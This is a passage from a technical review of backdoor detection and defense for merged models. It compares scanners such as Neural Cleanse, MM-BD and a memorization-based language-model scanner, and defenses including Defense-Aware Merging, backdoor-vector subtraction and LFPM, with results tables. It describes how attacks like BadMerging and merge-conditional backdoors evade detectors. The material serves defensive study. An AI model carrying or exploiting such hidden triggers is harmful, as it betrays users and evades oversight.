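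MM-BD makes no assumption about what the trigger looks like. For each class, it searches over possible inputs for the largest lead the class's score can have over all the others, then tests whether one class's lead is abnormally large. It reports a p-value, the probability of a lead at least that large if the model has no backdoor, and a value below 0.05 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues ran both on merged models in 2024. In the table, "own task" means the backdoor targeted the attacker's task, and "other task" means it targeted another contributor's.

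| Detector and attacker's dataset | Clean merge | BadMerging, own task | BadMerging, other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse index, CIFAR100 | 0.89 | 1.31 | 0.89 |
| Neural Cleanse index, ImageNet100 | 1.48 | 0.94 | 1.78 |
| MM-BD p-value, CIFAR100 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| MM-BD p-value, ImageNet100 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

The four compromised merges had an average Neural Cleanse index of about 1.2, well below the threshold of 2, and neither detector flagged any of them. A lower threshold wouldn't have helped much, because one compromised merge had a lower index than the clean merge it was compared with. Both detectors also missed all the compromised components in tests before merging.

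The test conditions favored the detectors because Zhang and colleagues ran them on the task that the backdoor targeted. Someone checking a six-task merge would have to scan all six tasks. But the results include no ordinary backdoor, so they don't show whether the detectors work on this type of model at all. BadMerging may be especially hard for Neural Cleanse because small patches can fool the clean base model too, in which case the attacker's class wouldn't stand out from the rest, but this explanation is a guess.

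The researchers also tried Scale-up, a filter that inspects each incoming picture rather than the model. They set it to flag pictures that scored higher than 90% of clean ones, so it would wrongly flag about a tenth of clean pictures. It still missed between 27% and 61% of the pictures with a trigger.

### Scanners for language models

Neural Cleanse doesn't transfer easily to language models because they have tens of thousands of possible next tokens instead of a short list of classes. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft narrows the search by exploiting memorization. Given only the formatting that comes before a user's message, a backdoored model often writes out examples from its training data, including poisoned ones that contain the trigger.

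The scanner collects 510 such outputs under different settings and extracts the fragments that recur. It then inserts the fragments into ordinary prompts and ranks them by three signs of a trigger:

- The model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- Its output becomes more predictable.
- Its answer differs greatly from the one it would otherwise have given.

Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behavior on a set of prompts.

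This test detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six that wrote insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the same calculation as before, that is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 21%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared it with two scanners from 2025. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's fixed output from the model's token probabilities. ICLScan measures how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt. Its user must know what the real backdoor does. The table gives the share of fixed-sentence backdoors each scanner detected.

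| Backdoored models | Number | BAIT | ICLScan | Memorization scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

(BAIT's percentages can't come from 6 or 12 models. They fit 7 and 13, so the comparison may not be exactly like for like.)

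Two features of the test probably made detection easier. Half of the training examples for the fixed-sentence backdoor contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorize it. The final check also needs a score suited to the harm, and the researchers used one score for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. A tester who doesn't know what harm to expect would have to try several scores.

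Memorization is much less useful when the trigger is a meaning instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to this trigger. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer such triggers from the model's internal activity when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

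Hughes and colleagues tried a more direct search. They added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, for a total of about 3.6 million prompts per model. The real trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 tests and was among the top three in 17. In practice, a tester could not be sure that the list included the trigger, especially if the trigger was several words long.

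The search also returned many false positives. On one model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates changed the label, so the trigger's first-place rank there was uninformative. In two other tests, so many other strings worked that the trigger ranked 23rd in one and 345th in the other. Methods that optimize a prompt automatically never found the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that overcome a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor.

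A tester who has the base model can also examine the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measures how strongly a model's task vector acts on each token in the early layers. This score is nearly useless on its own, because models fine-tuned from the same base tend to amplify the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, the rankings of all tokens had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean models from the same base (five are enough) and picks the token that stands out most.

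This method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, without running the suspect model. The models were small, with well under a billion weights, and the task was artificial. Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it with a backdoor that still works every time.

The method should suit someone checking components before a merge, because they already have the base model and can often find clean models fine-tuned from it. The merged model is probably harder to test, because merging scales down the trigger's trace along with the rest of the component's task vector, and the other components add traces of their own.

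Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, none of them merged, so their detection rates don't measure how well any of the three scanners works on a merged model. Merging might make the trigger harder to extract, because it dilutes the memorized examples as well as the backdoor, and the two needn't weaken at the same rate. The parent models may also have learned different formats for user messages. Since the scanner relies on the format used in the poisoned training, it would be sensible to scan a merged model once with each parent's format.

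A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a merged model is clean. According to Khilar, cryptographers have also shown that for some kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. The known proofs don't cover backdoors planted by fine-tuning on poisoned data, the method most of the attacks discussed so far use.

### Why testing the parts is not enough

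A merged model needs its own tests, even if its components were tested thoroughly, because merging can do more than weaken what the components contain. A component may carry a backdoor for a task that nobody tests it on, like the everyday-object classifier that made a merged model misread road signs.

Merging can also make a weakness worse. When run alone, the fingerprinted chat model described earlier refused forbidden questions almost as often as the original. After each was merged with a math model, the fingerprinted version refused far less often than the original version.

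Attackers can deliberately build components that pass inspection alone but misbehave once merged with others, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment Against Large Language Models*. A merged model may therefore misbehave even if careful testing found no problem in any of its components. Whoever makes or adopts a merged model has to test it in the exact form in which people will use it.

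## Weakening a backdoor during or after the merge

Testing a merged model may expose a backdoor, but the result is more often inconclusive. The person merging can still try to weaken any backdoor without knowing its trigger. Averaging with clean models for the same task weakens ordinary backdoors, but merge-resistant ones such as BadMerging and LoBAM often survive. Researchers have built three other defenses for merging. One masks suspicious weights during the merge, another subtracts a backdoor that the defender planted on purpose, and a third adds a model trained to resist triggers.

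### Masking suspicious weights

*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Defense-Aware Merging. The method uses a mask that assigns each weight a number between 0 and 1, and it multiplies every component's change to that weight by that number. Where the mask is 0, the merged model keeps the base model's weight. The defender needs a trustworthy base model and unlabeled pictures for every task in the merge, but doesn't need to know the trigger or which components are compromised.

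The method learns the mask by repeating four steps:

1. Apply the current mask to all the task vectors, then enlarge what remains to make up for what the mask removed, much as DARE does.
2. Merge the masked task vectors and adjust the merge coefficients until the merged model is more confident about ordinary pictures, as in AdaMerging.
3. For each task, compute a small change to the pictures that can stand in for the unknown trigger.
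4. Adjust the mask so that the merged model is confident about both the ordinary and the altered pictures.

In symbols, the mask $m$ minimizes

$$\sum_i \Big[ H(\theta_m, D_i) + \alpha\, H(\theta_m, D_i + \Delta_i) \Big] ,$$

where $\theta_m$ is the merged model under that mask, $H$ the entropy of its predictions, $D_i$ the pictures for task $i$, and $\Delta_i$ the computed change. A larger $\alpha$ favors safety over accuracy.

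The idea is that weights involved in a backdoor should react strongly to the stand-in trigger, so the mask should shrink them. But low entropy means that a model is confident, not that it is right. The published algorithm also picks the change in step 3 for making the model more confident. Nothing in the formula therefore penalizes a merged model that confidently gives the altered pictures the attacker's answer. (The paper describes two masks, one for skill and one for safety, but the implementation uses a single mask for both.)

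### How merge methods fare without the mask

Yang and colleagues tested the method on merges of six small CLIP models. In the first test, the two components for satellite pictures, RESISC45 and EuroSAT, carried a backdoor from TrojViT, an attack designed for this type of network. The table also includes SVHN, a house-number reading task whose component was clean. Concrete AdaMerging is the closest comparison for the new method because it learns a mask for skill alone.

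| Model | RESISC45 attack success | EuroSAT attack success | SVHN attack success | Accuracy over six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean components, unmerged | 42.1% | 24.4% | 36.2% | 91.2% |
| Simple average | 86.2% | 100% | 73.2% | 71.5% |
| Task arithmetic | 85.7% | 100% | 73.1% | 72.3% |
| TIES | 98.8% | 100% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Fisher merging | 24.5% | 94.6% | 62.2% | 76.3% |
| RegMean | 58.9% | 97.0% | 42.7% | 82.2% |
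| AdaMerging by layer | 54.9% | 91.5% | 38.2% | 85.5% |
| Concrete AdaMerging by layer | 46.0% | 95.7% | 44.7% | 85.9% |
| Defense-Aware Merging | 43.4% | 85.6% | 47.1% | 85.2% |

None of the existing methods removed the EuroSAT backdoor. The new method brought the rate on RESISC45 almost down to that of a clean component, but left it at 85.6% on EuroSAT, which is too high for a working defense.

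By contrast, ordinary backdoors succeeded 5% to 21% of the time after task arithmetic in Zhang and colleagues' six-task merges. The TrojViT triggers probably survive better because they already mislead models that have no backdoor. Averaged over the six tasks, the clean component models gave the attacker's answer for about a quarter of the triggered pictures.

Yang and colleagues also observed that the success rate on SVHN doubled after simple averaging, although the SVHN component was clean. They call this backdoor transfer and attribute it to weights that all the tasks share. Averaging also reduced accuracy on SVHN from 96% to 66%, which may explain part of the increase, since a model that recognizes digits poorly may be easier to mislead.

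Two of their other merges suggest the same for EuroSAT. Although the EuroSAT component was clean in both, the averaged model still had a success rate on that task of 85.6% when the compromised components were for handwritten digits and cars, and 83.5% when they were for house numbers and textures. If transfer were the main cause, the rate would probably depend more on which components were compromised. A merge of six clean components would settle the question, but the researchers compare their merges with unmerged clean components instead.

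The choice of merge method sometimes mattered much more than the added safety step. In a test with four compromised components, the car backdoor worked on 90.5% of triggered pictures after TIES and 53.8% after simple averaging, but on only 2.2% after layer-wise AdaMerging. The rate was 2.4% with a clean car component, so AdaMerging had already removed that backdoor without the added safety step.

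Three older repair methods, ANP, AWM and SAU, need labeled images and work on a finished model. In the test with two compromised components, they left the average attack success rate on the compromised tasks at about 73%, the same as layer-wise AdaMerging. In another test, which combined two kinds of backdoor, they lowered the rate slightly, from 66% to about 62%, while Defense-Aware Merging lowered it to 58%.

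The researchers also added BadMerging to their defended merges and concluded that the method withstands it, because the average success rate over six tasks rose by only about one point. But they don't report BadMerging's success rate without the defense or on its own target task, so the six-task average is weak evidence of whether the defense stopped it.

### Subtracting a known backdoor

Pawlak and colleagues propose a defense that needs no information about the attack and no data from the attacker's task. They call it injection backdoor vector subtraction. The defender fine-tunes the base model twice on any labeled dataset, once normally and once with a simple backdoor. The defender then subtracts a multiple of the resulting backdoor vector, $b_{\text{known}}$, from the merged model:

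$$\theta_{\text{defended}} = \theta_{\text{merged}} - s\, b_{\text{known}} .$$

Subtracting a known backdoor's vector can weaken an unknown backdoor if the two backdoors change the weights in partly the same direction. Adding a BadNets vector strengthens a BadMerging backdoor, so subtracting one should weaken it. If we take the measured similarities between the two kinds of vector (0.50 to 0.67) at face value, removing the shared direction would shorten the BadMerging vector to about 75% to 86% of its length. Even that reduction may be enough to stop the attack on many pictures.

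The defense weakened BadMerging when ten models for the same task were averaged and one of them was compromised. With $s = 0.5$, the attack success rate fell from 27.3% to 11.1% on CIFAR100 and from 84.0% to 50.7% on ImageNet100, while accuracy fell by about 0.7 points. Smaller multiples reduced both accuracy and the attack success rate by less. With $s = 0.1$, accuracy didn't fall, but the success rate on CIFAR100 fell by only two to four points, depending on which of two simple backdoors the defender had planted.

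Subtraction was much less effective against the stronger attack that combines several BadMerging variants. With four variants, the attack's success rate fell from 92.0% to 64.9% on CIFAR100, but only from 99.9% to 99.1% on ImageNet100. The defended results for five variants are identical to those for four, which may be a copying mistake. In the larger CLIP model, subtraction reduced the five-variant attack's success rate from 32.2% to 1.1% on CIFAR100, but in ConvNeXt the rate fell only from 100% to 97.0%.

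Subtraction shouldn't help against a backdoor whose vector has little in common with the defender's. Pawlak and colleagues tested it against BadMerging and the combined variants, which all exploit weaknesses of the same base model. Merge Hijacking, the attack on language models, doesn't use such a weakness, so there is less reason to expect its vector to share a direction with the defender's. An attacker who expects this defense could also train a backdoor to point away from the simple ones. The researchers describe subtraction as a simple baseline, not a final solution.

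### Merging in a model that resists triggers

In *From Parameters to Feature Space*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) train one more model and merge it into the already merged model, a method they call Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM). The defender needs the base model and a set of labeled images, which don't have to come from any of the merged tasks. They used 10,000 images from ImageNet.

The method relies on an approximate regularity called cross-task linearity. If two models come from the same base, the features of a model whose weights lie between theirs are close to the same mixture of their features:

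$$f\big((1-\alpha)\theta_1 + \alpha\theta_2\big) \approx (1-\alpha) f(\theta_1) + \alpha f(\theta_2) .$$

Suppose that a picture has features (4, 0) in one model and (0, 2) in the other. A model halfway between them should then have features near (2, 1). The error in this approximation is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\kappa\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\kappa$ limits how sharply the features curve as the weights change. The bound is largest halfway between the models, and it quadruples when the distance between them doubles. The approximation is therefore least reliable for models that fine-tuning has moved far apart.

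Cross-task linearity makes the training cheaper. To find out how a mixture of the merged model and the new model would behave, the defender can mix their features and doesn't have to build another merged model at every training step. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Split the merged model's features into two parts, one that identifies the right class for the ImageNet pictures and one that doesn't. LFPM looks for signs of the backdoor in the second part.
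2. Compute a pattern that can be added to any picture as a substitute for the trigger. It should barely affect the first part of the features in the base model, but should shift the second part strongly in the merged model, and in the same way for every picture. Backdoor triggers typically produce such a tight cluster.
3. Fine-tune the base model to classify pictures correctly with and without the pattern. Then continue training on mixtures of its features with the merged model's, each time altering the pattern slightly to cause as many errors as possible.
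4. Merge the new model with the old merge, giving it a share of $\alpha$.

Apart from a term for ordinary pictures, the objective in the later part of step 3 is

$$\min_{\theta_{\text{new}}}\; \max_{\lVert\Delta P\rVert \le r}\; \mathcal{L}\Big(h\big((1-\alpha)\,g(x_P;\theta_{\text{merged}}) + \alpha\, g(x_P;\theta_{\text{new}})\big),\, y\Big) .$$

Here $x_P$ is a picture with the altered pattern $P + \Delta P$, and $y$ is its correct class. The function $g$ computes features, $h$ turns them into class scores, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error. Training can also average this error over many values of $\alpha$, so the defense doesn't depend on one particular share.

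The theoretical argument for the split in step 1 has a gap. It requires a trigger's effect to be at right angles to every direction the output layer uses, but a working trigger changes the model's answer, which an effect of that kind couldn't do. The method is easier to justify by its results than by this argument.

Step 4 also dilutes the backdoor, as merging with any other clean model would. The low success rates therefore come from both dilution and the special training.

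### The results side by side

Zhu and colleagues compared LFPM with subtraction and several general repairs on small CLIP models merged across six tasks with task arithmetic. The attacker supplied the component for everyday objects and targeted the car task. SAU trains a model to resist inputs computed to mislead it. PAM trains a model so that small changes to its weights hardly increase its error.

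The table combines their results with those of the other two studies. Only rows with the same attack and merge are directly comparable. Defense-Aware Merging starts from Concrete AdaMerging, and its success rates are averages over the compromised tasks.

| Attack and merge | Defense | Attack success rate, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojViT, six tasks, two compromised | Defense-Aware Merging | 70.8% → 64.5% | 85.9% → 85.2% |
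| TrojViT, six tasks, four compromised | Defense-Aware Merging | 44.5% → 34.0% | 86.6% → 85.9% |
| BadMerging, ten models for CIFAR100 | Subtraction | 27.3% → 11.1% | 89.7% → 89.1% |
| BadMerging, ten models for ImageNet100 | Subtraction | 84.0% → 50.7% | 85.9% → 85.2% |
| BadMerging, six tasks | Subtraction | 98.4% → 64.2% | 63.6% → 42.9% |
| BadMerging, six tasks | SAU | 98.4% → 63.0% | 63.6% → 47.0% |
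| BadMerging, six tasks | PAM | 98.4% → 4.4% | 63.6% → 46.7% |
| BadMerging, six tasks | LFPM | 98.4% → 0.5% | 63.6% → 58.7% |
| LoBAM, six tasks | Subtraction | 86.1% → 8.6% | 58.4% → 38.8% |
| LoBAM, six tasks | SAU | 86.1% → 7.3% | 58.4% → 49.2% |
| LoBAM, six tasks | PAM | 86.1% → 3.1% | 58.4% → 52.2% |
| LoBAM, six tasks | LFPM | 86.1% → 3.8% | 58.4% → 54.5% |
| Attack adapted to LFPM, six tasks | Subtraction | 100% → 80.1% | 62.7% → 44.0% |
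| Attack adapted to LFPM, six tasks | SAU | 100% → 99.2% | 62.7% → 54.9% |
| Attack adapted to LFPM, six tasks | PAM | 100% → 18.1% | 62.7% → 49.1% |
| Attack adapted to LFPM, six tasks | LFPM | 100% → 2.4% | 62.7% → 57.1% |

LFPM has by far the best results against BadMerging. Its lead against LoBAM is small, because PAM had a slightly lower attack success rate and lost only about two points more accuracy than LFPM.

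Subtraction lowered accuracy by about 20 points in these merges, but by less than one point in those of Pawlak and colleagues. Pawlak and colleagues merged ten models for one task, and such a merge may lose less accuracy from subtraction than a merge of six different tasks. Zhu and colleagues may also have subtracted a larger multiple of the vector. Until someone explains the difference, a defender can't count on the smaller loss.

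LFPM reduces accuracy more on some tasks than on others. Against BadMerging, it lowered average accuracy by five points. Accuracy stayed at 68% on everyday objects but fell from 62% to 46% on satellite pictures and from 43% to 33% on road signs. The extra model was trained on ImageNet, which contains few pictures of the latter two kinds, so the defense probably reduces accuracy most on tasks whose pictures differ from the defender's own.

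The undefended merge was also weak. It recognized 43% of road signs, compared with 94% for the road-sign component alone, and its average accuracy of 63.6% was well below the 76.5% that Zhang and colleagues got from a clean merge of the same six tasks. A test on a better merge would show more clearly how much LFPM reduces accuracy.

A trigger can also disturb tasks that the attacker didn't target. In the undefended BadMerging merge, the trigger changed the model's answer on 69.6% of pictures from the other five tasks. LFPM reduced this to 11.7%, as calculated from the individual task results. (The paper gives an average of 9.85%, which doesn't match those results.) Against LoBAM, LFPM left the share at 26.7% overall and 50% on road signs.

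LFPM is also the only one of the three merging defenses whose developers tested it against an attacker who knew how it worked. This attacker trained the backdoor to mix its features with those of ordinary pictures from the target class, which makes the split in step 1 harder. The attacker also trained it to keep working on mixtures of clean and triggered features. With LFPM applied, the attack's success rate rose only from 0.5% to 2.4%. This is encouraging, but LFPM's developers designed the attack themselves, and outside researchers might find a better one.

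All results in the table come from image classifiers. Averaging is the only defense discussed here that researchers have tried on merged language models. LFPM would need substantial changes to work on text because its substitute trigger is a pattern added to a picture. Subtraction would be easy to apply to a language model, but its effect there is unknown.

### Leaving the component out or replacing it

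If a defender knows which component is compromised, leaving it out of the merge is simpler than any of these methods. However, the merged model will then perform that component's task only as well as the base model and the other components allow.

A BadMerging patch may also keep working because it exploits a weakness in the base model. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the clean car component alone gave the attacker's answer for 79.3% of the car pictures with the patch. With LFPM, the merged model did so for fewer than 1%, so LFPM also removed most of a weakness that existed without the backdoor.

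Replacing the component with a clean one for the same task largely avoids both problems, but the defender has to find a trustworthy substitute or train one, which requires labeled data for the task. The training can be short. Zhu and colleagues trained each of their components with five passes over its dataset. LFPM also involves training a model, so a defender who already has the data may need no more computation to train a replacement than to use LFPM.

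A defender who suspects a component can add a clean model for the same task without removing the suspected one. When Yang and colleagues did this for both compromised tasks in their first test of Defense-Aware Merging, the average attack success rate over all six tasks fell from 35.8% to 24.5%, about the same as for the unmerged clean components. Accuracy rose slightly, from 85.2% to 85.8%. The added models lowered the attack success rate far more than the method's mask, which had reduced it by only about two points compared with Concrete AdaMerging.

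If every component is suspect, this defense would need six clean models for a merge of six downloaded ones, and a defender who had six clean models could merge those instead.
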